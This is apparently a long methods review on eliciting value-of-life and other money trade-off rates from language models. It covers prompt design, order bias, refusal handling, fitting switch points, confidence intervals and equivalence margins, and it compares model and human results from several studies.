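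Simpler errors come from miscounting the payment or the risk cut. A household of three that would pay $120 for each member's safety pays $360 in all, and dividing $360 by one person's risk cut triples the VSL. People who would pay $120 once might instead agree to $24 a year for five years (ignoring interest), and a researcher who treats the $24 as the whole payment gets a fifth of the true VSL. If the risk cut lasts ten years and the researcher counts only one, the VSL comes out about ten times too high.

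Delay also lowers the baseline. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $12 million for a death prevented in 20 years is worth about $6.6 million today, so the baseline should be lower for a question about a slow-acting pollutant than for one about traffic deaths next year.

The ratio of 2 in the income row is correct if the VSL rises in proportion to income. With the OECD's lower and upper elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio would be 1.4 or 2.8. If a prompt gives no income, the model's answer depends on an unstated one, and nobody can tell which adjustment to make. Yan and colleagues avoided this by stating the driver's hourly wage, from $15 to $50, and the purpose of the trip.

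The currency row uses the OECD's 2012 recommendation for its members, $3 million in 2005 dollars or $4.6 million in 2022 dollars. The human figure would still be too low if it were corrected for inflation but not for growth in real incomes.

The model and human figures must also be the same statistic, either both means or both medians. In its 2025 recommendations, the OECD estimates a median VSL by multiplying the mean by the ratio of median to mean household income, which is 80% in the United States. A mean of $12 million becomes a median of $9.6 million. A model with a VSL of $18 million is therefore at 1.5 times the human mean but almost 1.9 times the human median.

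Arithmetic can correct for differences in household size, the number of payments, the currency year and, roughly, income. But if one answer is about certain death and the other about a small risk, or one is about children and the other about adults, the comparison requires a new question or a different baseline.

### Preventing recall

Models' training data includes plenty of text about the VSL. If a model recognises a VSL question, it can multiply $10 million by a risk of 1 in 100,000 and accept any cost up to $100. Its answers will agree well with official figures, but they only show that it can reproduce the official figure and multiply.

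Unpublished human data are the best protection against a model recalling the human results. Abdel Haq and colleagues collected GPT-5.4's choices before they published the human results. They illustrated the task with stories from outside the experiment so that the real ones were less likely to become public during data collection. But the approximate size of a VSL is public knowledge, so unpublished results help most when the task doesn't look like a VSL question.

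A researcher who has to use published results can disguise their source. Alexander and Kling left out the published name of the water quality scale. The original respondents hadn't seen the name either, so omitting it didn't make the model's question differ from theirs. The researchers acknowledge that this reduces the risk of the model recalling the published results but doesn't remove it. A useful extra check is to show the model the question in a separate conversation and ask which study it comes from and what people answered.

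### Order, repetition and version

Models may favour an option because of its position. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 2,500 pairs of stories, showing each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the probability of choosing a story by about 11 percentage points on average where the model's confidence in its choice was at least 80%, and by about 28 points where it was below 60%. Order therefore has the largest effect at a switch point, where the model's confidence is lowest. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its order bias was about five times as strong as people's and in the opposite direction.

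Each question should therefore appear equally often with its options in either order. A yes/no question should list "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Alexander and Kling listed "no" first throughout, and they warn that a bias towards "yes" could explain why some of the models they tested agreed at nearly every price. Option labels also affect the bias. GPT-4o showed little average bias with the labels A and B, but a clear bias with X and Y.

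Each price needs more than one answer. With ten answers, a yes share near 50% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so an evenly split model could easily answer yes to three or seven of ten offers. A hundred answers bring the standard error down to 5 points. But repetition reduces only the noise within one wording. Alexander and Kling also asked models for the highest tax a household should pay, and letting them reason first multiplied the answers by 2.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.3 for GPT-4o, an effect that repeating one wording would not have revealed. A few different wordings with 50 answers each are usually more informative than one wording with 500.

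The model has to stay the same throughout. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so Abdel Haq and colleagues used a dated version, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. Alexander and Kling could access their two newest models only under undated names. They collected some answers a week after the others, so some of their comparisons may involve two versions of the same model.

### A rule for refusals

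Models sometimes refuse to put a price on life, and how the researcher counts those refusals can decide the result. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times with the cost set at $180, and gets 45 replies of yes, 15 of no and 40 refusals. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, 75% of the answers are yes and the switch point must be above $180, but if they count as no, only 45% are yes and it must be below $180.

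*AI as Decision-Maker* (2024), for example, reports refusals separately from answers. Thirty models were each asked about their attitude to financial risk 180 times, with the options in varying order. For each model, the paper lists the number of refusals and then gives the shares of cautious, neutral and risk-seeking answers among the remaining replies.

Human surveys also lose people. Some respondents reject the trade, some give unusable answers and some don't pay attention. Abdel Haq and colleagues excluded 696 of the 3,746 people who completed their first survey, mostly because they had spent less than 30 seconds on a pair of stories. The rule for the model should follow the rule in the human study as closely as possible:

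- If the human study dropped people who rejected the trade, drop the model's refusals from the main estimate. If it counted them as no, do the same for the model.
- Treat a reply that can't be read as yes or no as a missing answer, and not as a refusal.
- Give the share of refusals at each price. If a model refuses more often as the price rises, dropping those replies removes answers mainly from one end of the curve.
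- Repeat the estimate with refusals treated the other way. If the conclusion changes, say so.

The researcher should settle all this before seeing any results, because it is easy to prefer whichever rule gives the more interesting ratio. Before the second round of their study, Alexander and Kling fixed their scoring rule and stored some of their predictions in a dated public record of their files.

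### From yes and no to a rate

A town is considering a safety programme that would lower each resident's risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Every resident would pay the same amount once. A model decides whether to approve the programme at a range of costs. (This example is invented, as are all its numbers.) If t is the cost per resident, the usual curve is

Pr(yes) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a − bt))]

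Here a describes how willing the model is to approve a free programme, and b describes how quickly that willingness falls with each extra dollar. Cedro and colleagues fitted the same curve to cash offers, except that here b has a minus sign before it because the money is a cost. The switch point is therefore t = a/b.

If the fit gives a = 3.6 and b = 0.02, the switch point is 3.6/0.02 = $180. The curve puts the chance of a yes at 83% at a cost of $100, 50% at $180 and 17% at $260. As a check, the first cost at which fewer than half of the raw answers are yes should be close to $180. If it is $300, the curve fits badly and its switch point means little.

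If a model approves 95% of the time at every cost, its curve is flat and yields no rate. Because b is close to zero, small chance differences in b produce very different values of a/b. With a = 2.9, b = 0.0001 gives a switch point of $29,000, while b = −0.0001 gives minus $29,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its answers in the first round of the river study, even at $3,000 a year. The right entry for such a model is "no rate", along with the highest price it accepted.

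Random answers flatten the curve but have little effect on the switch point. If a fifth of a model's answers are coin tosses, its yes share falls from 83% to 77% at $100 and rises from 17% to 23% at $260, but the curve still crosses 50% at $180. Similarly, Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that in their regressions, every coefficient shrinks by 20% if 20% of respondents choose at random, so the ratio between two coefficients doesn't change. In the curve above, the estimated switch point can still shift a little if most of the prices lie on one side of it, and it becomes less precise in any case.

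A bias towards one answer does not cancel out. If a fifth of the answers are yes whatever the cost, the curve crosses 50% at about $206 instead of $180. Asking the question with the options in both orders helps to reveal this kind of error. Abels and colleagues go further and estimate random lapses together with the preferences, so that the lapses don't distort the preference estimates.

### The comparison ratio and its interval

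To convert the switch point into a VSL, divide it by the risk cut:

VSL = $180 / (1/100,000) = $18 million

Suppose a matched human survey gives $12 million. The comparison ratio is then 18/12 = 1.5, so the model gives up 1.5 times as much money as people do to prevent a death.

The model's rate and the human rate are both uncertain, and their errors are best combined on a logarithmic scale. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 both mean that one rate is double the other, but their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that models value life more than people do overall. On a log scale, the two ratios are equally far from 1 and average out to 1. The size of the gap also doesn't depend on which rate is the numerator, and the interval around the ratio can't include negative values, which would be meaningless.

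Let the standard error be 0.10 for the log of the model's rate and 0.30 for the log of the human one. For small values, these are close to errors of 10% and 30%. If the two errors are independent, the calculation is

log of the ratio = ln(1.5) = 0.405

standard error = √(0.10² + 0.30²) = 0.316

95% interval = 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.316, or −0.214 to 1.025

Converting back with the exponential function gives an interval of 0.81 to 2.79 for the ratio. This is consistent with agreement (a ratio of 1), but also with the model valuing life at more than two and a half times the human rate.

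Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the human data. Even if the researcher asked the model the question enough times to reduce its standard error to zero, the interval would only narrow to between 0.83 and 2.70. Narrowing it further would require better human data.

The model's standard error can also be too small if a researcher ignores that answers to the same wording of a prompt resemble each other. The researcher should therefore resample whole wordings instead of single replies. Abdel Haq and colleagues did the equivalent with human data, calculating part of their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of respondents and keeping each person's answers together. The ratio of the model's rate to the human rate also works for rates that don't involve money. If a model's answers equate four 60-year-olds with one 20-year-old and people's answers equate seven with one, the ratio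 is 4/7, or 0.57.

### Showing agreement

Researchers often report a ratio that doesn't differ significantly from 1 as a match, which makes imprecise studies more likely to find one. A survey of five people would give an interval so wide that almost any model would match it. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's valuation of a longer life was 44% above the human one, with a standard error of 24 percentage points, and could not reject equality. But a 95% interval from those figures runs from about −2% to 91%, so the model's valuation could well be nearly double the human one.

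Economists faced this problem earlier, when they tested whether a value from one place could be used in another. Kristofersson and Navrud (2005), in *Validity Tests of Benefit Transfer*, argue that such tests should not start by assuming the values are equal, because theory predicts that values vary by context. They recommend equivalence tests, which drug researchers had long used. An equivalence test assumes that two values differ by more than some margin unless the data show otherwise.

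The margin is the largest difference that still counts as agreement. It can be based on the spread of human estimates, since it makes little sense to require a model to be closer to people than careful human studies are to each other. Central US values for the VSL differ by a factor of about 1.5, which suggests a margin from 0.67 (1/1.5) to 1.5. *Benefit transfer in Europe*, by Ready, Navrud and colleagues, surveyed people in five countries at the same time about what they would pay to avoid episodes of ill health. Using one country's values to estimate another's gave an average error of 38%, which would suggest a margin of about 1.4.

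A margin based on the widest human intervals would be too generous. The full range for the United States spans a factor of nearly six. With a margin of six and a baseline of $12 million, any model value between $2 million and $72 million would count as consistent with the human data.

With a margin of 0.67 to 1.5, four results are possible:

| Comparison ratio | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
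| 1.5 | 0.81–2.79 | Inconclusive |
| 1.1 | 0.90–1.34 | Agreement within the margin |
| 1.2 | 1.09–1.32 | A real difference, but within the margin |
| 3.0 | 2.03–4.44 | Disagreement beyond the margin |

The first row is the town's safety programme. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which would run from 0.89 to 2.52 and lead to the same conclusion.

That study could never have shown agreement. Its 95% interval extends a factor of 1.86 either side of the estimate, so even a ratio of exactly 1 would have had an interval from 0.54 to 1.86, wider than the margin. A researcher can check for this problem in advance using the expected standard errors. For a margin of 1.5, the combined standard error has to be below about 0.21, but the human survey's standard error alone is 0.30. The researcher can then either find better human data or look only for large differences.

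### What to report

The result for the town could take two sentences: "The model's rate was 1.5 times the human one (95% interval 0.81 to 2.79). We can neither show nor rule out agreement within a factor of 1.5." For readers to check that result, or to redo it with a different baseline, the report also has to give:

- the full prompt and the wording of the human survey, with every difference between them;
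- the model's dated version, the dates of the runs, and the settings for randomness and reasoning;
- the prices, the number of answers at each price, and the share of yes answers in each option order;
- the rule for refusals, the number of them, and the exclusions in the human study;
- the human population, its income, and whether the figure is a mean or a median;
- both rates in their original units, then each adjustment for income, currency year, household size and time span;
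- the margin of agreement, the reason for it, and whether the researcher chose it before seeing the results;
- every model and wording tested, including those that gave no rate.

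## What comparisons have found when money is traded for life, health or time

Researchers have compared language models with people on trades between income and years of life, between taxes and cleaner rivers, and between money and travel time or a better hotel room. Some of the models' rates are close to people's, and others are many times higher. The experiment on years of life is the most relevant to the value of a statistical life (VSL).

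### Choosing between two lives

In their life-story experiment, Abdel Haq and colleagues asked people and GPT-5.4 which of two completed lives they would prefer for themselves. A research assistant had written 28 template stories, half about men and half about women, before language models were in wide use. Each describes a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death in a few paragraphs. A sample story is about a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

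For each pair of stories, the researchers set five details at random:

- the age at death, from 60 to 90;
- the annual household income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation;
- the year of death, from 2000 to 2019, which together with the age fixes the year of birth;
- a sentence about hardship at work, which appeared in one of the two stories in a quarter of the pairs;
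- a sentence about good health before the final illness, which appeared equally often.

Characters were randomly assigned to die at 65 or 85, so a preference for the longer life can't be due to long-lived characters having happier marriages. The two characters in each pair were the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by at most a factor of five.

The researchers registered the human study in March 2025 as *Living Large or Long* (2025) and recruited Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform. Most respondents returned for a second round of six pairs. The sample, weighted to match American adults by age, gender, race, education and income, contains 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

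The researchers told GPT-5.4 to answer as an adult American. Its instructions otherwise closely followed the human ones, including a note that all incomes were before tax and in today's money. For direct answers, the researchers began the model's reply with "I prefer the life of the person in Option", so it only had to add the letter. For reasoned answers, the model reasoned through the choice before giving a letter. One published example paired a married person who has a household income of $124,000 and dies at 79 with the musician, who has $83,000 and dies at 73. The model leaned towards the married person in all four reasoning summaries for this pair.

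The model was therefore predicting what Americans choose, and might still give a user different advice or spend a safety budget differently.

### How often people and the model agreed

Two Americans who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first, so its answers predicted a person's choice better than another person's answers did.

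Part of this advantage comes from the model's consistency. When people saw a pair again four weeks later, they picked the same life 74% of the time. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5.4 repeated its choice about 92% of the time with direct answers and 94% with reasoning. The correlation between first and second choices was 0.49 for people, 0.83 for the model with direct answers and 0.88 for the model with reasoning.

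To separate noise from real disagreement, the researchers assumed that each person has a fixed preference for every pair but answers at random some of the time. If n is the share of random answers, two answers by the same person are related only when neither is random, so

repeat correlation = (1 − n)²

For people, n = 1 − √0.489, or about 0.30. For GPT-5.4 it is 0.09 with direct answers and 0.06 with reasoning.

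The researchers estimate that even without this noise, 80% of people on average would prefer one life in a pair and 20% would prefer the other. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, and that its answers to the rest were in effect guesses. Both figures have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the model may have inferred the majority's preference in every pair. But answers that always match the majority don't show that, on average, a fifth of people prefer the other life.

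### The price of a longer life

A model could pick the same lives as people and still trade income for years at a different rate. To estimate the rates, the researchers fitted a regression that gives each randomised detail a weight in the choice. The table shows GPT-5.4's weights as multiples of the human weights, so a positive number means the detail moved the model's choices in the same direction as people's.

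| Detail | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Good health | 1 | 4.69 | 3.59 |
| Year of birth | 1 | 2.37 | 0.66 |
| Story shown first | 1 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

Dividing the weight on length of life by the weight on income cancels out the effect of random answers, as explained earlier, and gives the comparison ratio:

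direct answers: 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45

reasoned answers: 2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27

In the paper's unrounded data, GPT-5.4's trade-off rate is 1.44 times people's when it answers directly and 2.26 times when it reasons first. If the average American would give up 10% of their income every year to die at 80 instead of 75, GPT-5.4 would give up about 14% when answering directly and 21% when reasoning first. The 10% is an invented figure, because the paper gives the model's rates only relative to people's.

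The table gives two intervals for each ratio, one calculated from percentage differences, as the researchers did, and one on a log scale.

| Ratio of the model's rate to people's | Estimate | 95% interval from percentages | 95% interval on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life, direct | 1.44 | 0.98–1.91 | 1.05–1.99 |
| Length of life, reasoned | 2.26 | 1.39–3.14 | 1.54–3.33 |
| Hardship at work, direct | 0.68 | 0.34–1.03 | 0.41–1.13 |
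| Hardship at work, reasoned | 1.75 | 0.81–2.69 | 1.02–3.00 |

Only the reasoned rate for length of life differs significantly from the human rate on both scales. The direct rate is borderline, because its interval narrowly excludes equality on the log scale but includes it on the other. None of the four results shows agreement within a factor of 1.5, the margin suggested earlier for the VSL.

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting people's choices but moved its trade-off rate for length of life further from theirs. Its rate for hardship rose from about a third below the human rate to three-quarters above it. Researchers might therefore turn reasoning on to predict which life people will choose, but leave it off to estimate people's trade-off rates.

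Reasoning also reversed GPT-5.4's order bias, described earlier, so that it was in the same direction as people's but 1.7 times as strong. This bias should have little effect on the ratios, because the researchers randomised the order of the stories and controlled for it in the regression.

The experiment gives no usable rate for health. The large weights of 4.69 and 3.59 are multiples of people's own response to the good-health sentence, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. The sentences were also mild. One mentioned mountain biking on Saturday mornings, and another described the musician as taking care of herself and seldom being ill.

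People and the model agreed more closely on the stories as a whole. The regression gives each of the 28 templates a value in terms of income, which covers everything the researchers did not randomise, such as marriage, friendships and the cause of death. When people valued a template more, GPT-5.4 also valued it more, by about the same amount. The slope of the line relating the two sets of values was 1.00 for direct answers and 1.28 for reasoned ones, and neither differs significantly from 1. People's values accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's direct values and 58% of the variation in its reasoned ones.

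### Other models and more detailed prompts

The researchers repeated the experiment with six older or smaller OpenAI models. The table shows the difference between each model's rates and the human rates.

| Model | Repeat correlation | Length of life | Hardship at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.83 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.88 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.79 | +42% | +76% |
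| o4-mini | 0.62 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | −31% | −31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.78 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | −72% | +34% |

The highest model rate for length of life is about eight times the lowest, although one company made all the models and they were given the same stories. GPT-4o's rate for length of life was the closest to the human rate, even though it repeated its own choices least reliably. A researcher who chose the model after seeing the results could therefore find either near-perfect agreement with people or a large gap.

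An earlier, more detailed trial of the trade-off with GPT-4o used three pairs of stories. Researchers kept one story in each pair fixed and varied the other across 100 combinations of income and age at death, asking about each combination 50 times. The model generally became more likely to choose the varied life as its income and length increased, but the pattern was much clearer for one pair than for another.

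The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.4 would imitate respondents more accurately if given more information about them. They first added each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then their answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important it is to live a long life. Both additions changed many of the model's choices, but agreement with people barely changed. For direct answers, the gap on length of life rose from 44% to 61% with the personal details, then fell to 35% when the attitudes were added. For reasoned answers, it fell from 126% to 95% and then 64%, but the model's values for whole stories became much less like people's. A model that adapts to information about a user may therefore still get that user's trade-off rate wrong.

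### Votes on cleaner rivers

In the 2023 river survey that Alexander and Kling gave to models, households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins voted on policies that would each charge every household a fixed annual tax for five years. The survey rated the state of the water from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded).

The researchers tested nine policies, pairing each of three improvements with each of three areas. The improvements were raising all water by one level, raising any water worse than Level 3 to Level 3, and raising any water worse than Level 2 to Level 2. The areas were the household's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, and the whole region, which is about 25 times larger. Six models advised on each policy at ten tax levels and three household incomes, answering ten times per combination. This produced 16,200 votes, of which only two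 were unreadable.

Some models voted yes almost regardless of price. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved every policy in the first round, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for the distant watershed but approved almost any tax for the household's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had clear demand curves, with yes votes falling to 0% and 8% at $3,000.

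The older models gave very different answers when the researchers asked for the highest tax a household should pay instead of asking for a vote. For a household with an income of $100,000, Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet both models voted for taxes of $3,000 on an income of $75,000. Neither set of answers can be treated as a model's trade-off rate without a reason to prefer one question format.

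The models did much better on scope. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, at the lowest income, valued raising water to Level 2 less than raising it to Level 3, and the difference was small enough to be chance. In all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score, the models would pay less for the distant watershed than for the household's own.

The models had more trouble with the size of the area. Cleaning up the whole region should be worth at least as much as cleaning up the household's watershed, which is part of it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less in five of eight comparisons. In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pay $1,620 a year for the local improvement and $919 for the regional one. The two newest models passed every comparison that the researchers could score. For all three improvements, the human averages are also slightly lower for the region than for the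 local watershed, but the differences are within the margin of error.

Models that passed these tests still gave values that were not close to people's. The table shows some of the estimates, in dollars a year, for a household with an income of $75,000.

| Policy | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level better, own watershed | 316 | 1,155 | 1,623 |
| At least Level 3, own watershed | 217 | 1,220 | 1,184 |
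| At least Level 2, own watershed | 492 | 1,808 | 3,156 |
| One level better, distant watershed | 165 | 462 | 925 |
| One level better, whole region | 300 | 1,463 | 2,066 |

Across all nine policies, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates average about four times the human means (2.8 to 5.6 times for individual policies), and GPT-5.6 Terra's average about six times (3.6 to 8.4). The $3,156 figure is above the highest tax in the study, so it comes from extending the fitted curve.

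For the best local improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 would have the household pay 2.4% of its income each year, while people would pay about 0.7%. The human figures are in 2021 dollars and are averaged across watersheds of different sizes, but neither is likely to explain a gap this large.

The newest models were closer to people in relative terms. People would pay roughly half as much for the distant watershed as for their own, and Claude Sonnet 5 would pay about 40% as much. It might therefore give sensible advice on which river to clean first, even if it misjudges how much to spend.

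Income also had the expected direction but the wrong size. In 69 comparisons, a higher household income never lowered a model's value. For the two newest models, however, a 1% rise in income raised the value by between 1% and 2.2%, while studies of people usually find well under 1%. The gap with people therefore depends on which household the model is advising. If the income elasticity is 1.5 for a model and 0.5 for people, a ratio of 4 at an income of $75,000 falls to about 1.9 at $35,000. (These elasticities are only examples.)

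### Travel time

The closest match with a human figure comes from Yan and colleagues. GPT-4o's rankings of car journeys implied an average value of $7.92 for an hour of travel time, which is within the human benchmark of $6.02 to $10.56. That benchmark comes from the 2001 survey of drivers and is adjusted for inflation.

The match holds only at the survey's original prices. For a young woman with a degree who earns $35 an hour and is on a business trip, the researchers' fitted equations give a value of time of about $8.60 an hour at those prices and $30 at prices based on current tolls. The drivers' answers are a doubtful baseline for the $30 figure.

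GPT-4o also responded less to income than people do. When the hourly wage rose from $15 to $50, the value it placed on an hour of travel rose by only 30%, from $6.74 to $8.77. At $15, the lowest wage, it valued travel time at 45% of pay, compared with 14% to 26% in the human study. In the river study, by contrast, the newest models responded to income more than people do.

### Hotel rooms

The human figures in the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues come from guests at a Hong Kong hotel. The table shows each model's willingness to pay divided by the guests' willingness to pay, for prompts that contained no information about the user.

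| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One floor higher | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hotel club | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Better minibar | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Smartphone | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Free cancellation | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

No single multiplier would make any model's prices match those of a typical guest. GPT-4o's price for the view is about a sixth of the human price, while its price for free cancellation is almost six times the human price, so an average across the six features would hide both gaps.

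The length of a description can change how much a model is willing to pay. Llama was willing to pay HK$1,874 for the club when the prompt said that it included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, but only HK$864 when the researchers removed that detail. A question about a safety programme could have the same problem if it describes the lives saved at much greater length than the cost.

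Telling the models about the user had a much larger effect. When the user was on a business trip paid for by their employer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's willingness to pay for the club came to HK$92,562 a night, about 180 times the figure for business travellers in the human study. The most expensive room in the experiment cost only HK$3,200, so the estimate mainly shows that price had almost no effect on the model's choices. When the user was a student on a tight budget, the same model always chose the cheaper room, so the researchers could not estimate a rate.

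*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) screens out some of these cases. It tests how formatting alone affects willingness to pay for shorter flights and other goods, using all 64 combinations of six small prompt edits. It calculates a rate only if a higher price makes the model less likely to choose an option and the effect is at least twice its standard error. Otherwise it treats the rate as undefined. This rule would exclude a model whose choices don't respond to price, but not one whose choices respond clearly to price and still imply an implausible value for the good.

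### Waiting, walking and pain

Cedro and colleagues' study of cash offers reports no human benchmark, but it shows how much models can differ on the same question. Gemini 2.0 Flash required €0.20 to make a user wait another hour for an appointment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required about 55 times as much. Four of the six models required between €1 and €5 for a painful electric shock at half the user's tolerance, while GPT-4o required about €149.

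Small changes to the question also changed these prices. GPT-4o's price for the hour's wait fell by more than half, to €2.49, when the user asked in the first person. Llama 3.3 70B accepted less than €1 in English but refused every offer up to €1,000 in Chinese. Mixtral 8x22B required €32 if the appointment was with a family doctor and €2.10 if it was with a lawyer. Most of the models also undervalued or turned down money offered for no inconvenience. Some explained that such an offer seemed suspicious, a reaction people sometimes have too.

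Most people would probably want more than €0.20 to wait an hour, but the study has no human answers to check this against. The ranking of the models is also a poor guide to which one is best for users, because a model that demands more money for waiting protects the user's time but may turn down offers the user would accept.

He and colleagues used newer models and varied the user's country, again without human answers to the same question. They compared the models' prices for an hour's delay with national income and a patience score from surveys of people. Averaged over five models, the price was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative gap, with $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa. The Africa price was close to the lowest offer in the test.

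Average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries in how DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 priced an hour. Patience explained less than 30% for every model. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 thus seem to price an hour largely by what people in a country earn, as many economists do. That may be reasonable when the user is deciding how to spend their own time. But if a model used the same method in decisions about safety, it would put a lower price on protecting people in poorer countries, which is hard to defend when someone else is paying.

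### How far these results can stand in for a VSL or a QALY value

A short search of arXiv and PubMed, two databases of research papers, found no study that directly elicits EQ-5D health weights, a VSL or a money value for a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) from language models, though one may exist elsewhere. For now, the results above are the closest substitutes, and each lacks something important.

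| Study | Human benchmark | What it lacks as a measure of the VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | 2,907 Americans, same stories | A small risk of death, and any death before 60 |
| Alexander and Kling | Published averages, same survey | Any effect on death or illness |
| Yan and colleagues | Drivers in a 2001 study | Any effect on death or illness |
| Reusens and colleagues | Guests at a Hong Kong hotel | Any effect on death or illness |
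| Cedro and colleagues | None | Any risk of death, and a human figure |
| He and colleagues | None, only national statistics | Any risk of death, and a human figure |

The life stories state the age at death as a certainty, so they can't be used to tell how a model would handle a risk of 1 in 100,000. Luttmer (2024), in *Living Large or Long?*, presents the story method as an alternative to estimates based on very small risks of death. Multiplying the OECD's VSL for the United States, $8.5 million, by the ratios from the stories would give GPT-5.4 a VSL of about $12 million with direct answers and $19 million with reasoning. This calculation assumes that a model which overvalues extra years by some factor will overvalue small cuts in risk by the same factor.

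The payments also differ, since a longer life in the stories may come with a lower income every year, while people in a VSL survey usually give up a single sum or a few payments. Everyone in the stories lives to at least 60, so the results don't cover earlier deaths, such as that of a 30-year-old in a car crash. The true ratio for a VSL could therefore be higher or lower than 1.44 or 2.26. The life stories still make it less likely that GPT-5.4, when it imitates an American, treats extra years as almost worthless or as worth any price.

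The river study's design is closer to that of a VSL survey. A model votes on a public programme that a household would pay for through a tax, and the price varies. A researcher could keep this design, replace the cleaner water with a lower risk of death, and run the same tests of price, scope and income. The ratios of four and six can't be assumed to hold for risk of death, because they apply to an environmental good and the hotel study shows that a model can value one good far more than people do and another far less.

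No existing comparison is a good substitute for a direct test using QALYs. The health sentences in the life stories gave no reliable human rate, and the electric shocks had no human benchmark and lasted only a moment. A direct test could give a model the time trade-off interview described earlier and use the new British value set as the human baseline.

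## What comparisons have found when some people's lives are traded for others'

A model's choices can also imply a rate at which it would trade lives in one group for lives in another. The best-known estimates, from February 2025, implied that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. The researchers did not use a person trade-off to get this rate, though it resembles the answer to one. Later work has found that such rates depend heavily on the wording, the answer options and the task.

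### From forced choices to a rate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as a number of people from one country surviving a terminal illness and a different number from another country doing so. The prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only A or B as an answer. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and used both orders of the options.

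They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that saving 100 people from one country has a mean utility of 2, saving 100 from another has a mean of 1, and both variances are 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The difference of 1 is divided by √1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model picks the first outcome 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best reproduced all of a model's answers. They didn't ask about every pair, and concentrated on outcomes that they had rarely tested or whose utilities seemed close.

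The last step links the outcomes that concern the same group. If N is the number of people saved, the researchers fitted

U(N) = a ln N + b

to each group's utilities. The slope a describes how strongly the model responds to numbers, and b is the utility of saving one person, because ln 1 is 0. On this curve, going from 10 people to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The researchers dropped any group that the curve fitted badly. For the rest, the number of people from group X that is as good as n people from group Y is the number at which the two utilities are equal:

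N = exp[(a_Y ln n + b_Y − b_X) / a_X]

### Why the rate depends on the number of people

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0 for group X, and a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 for group Y. Saving one person from Y then has a utility of 0.5, as much as saving e^0.5 = 1.65 people from X. But saving 100 people from Y has a utility of 0.8 × 4.61 + 0.5 = 4.18, only as much as saving about 66 people from X.

| People saved from Y | Equally good number from X | X for each Y |
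|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 66 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 414 | 0.41 |

The two groups count equally at about 12 people, with the model favouring Y below that number and X above it. A researcher could report either bias from the same answers by choosing where on the curves to read the rate. The rate is the same at every number only if both groups' curves have the same slope.

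An extreme rate can also come from a weak response to the number of people saved. Suppose both groups have a slope of 0.5 and b is 1.15 higher for Y. One person from Y then counts as much as exp(1.15/0.5), or about ten, people from X. With a slope of 1, the same difference in b would give a rate of only 3.2. A rate of ten may mean that the model strongly favours Y, or that it hardly distinguishes between saving 100 people and saving 1,000.

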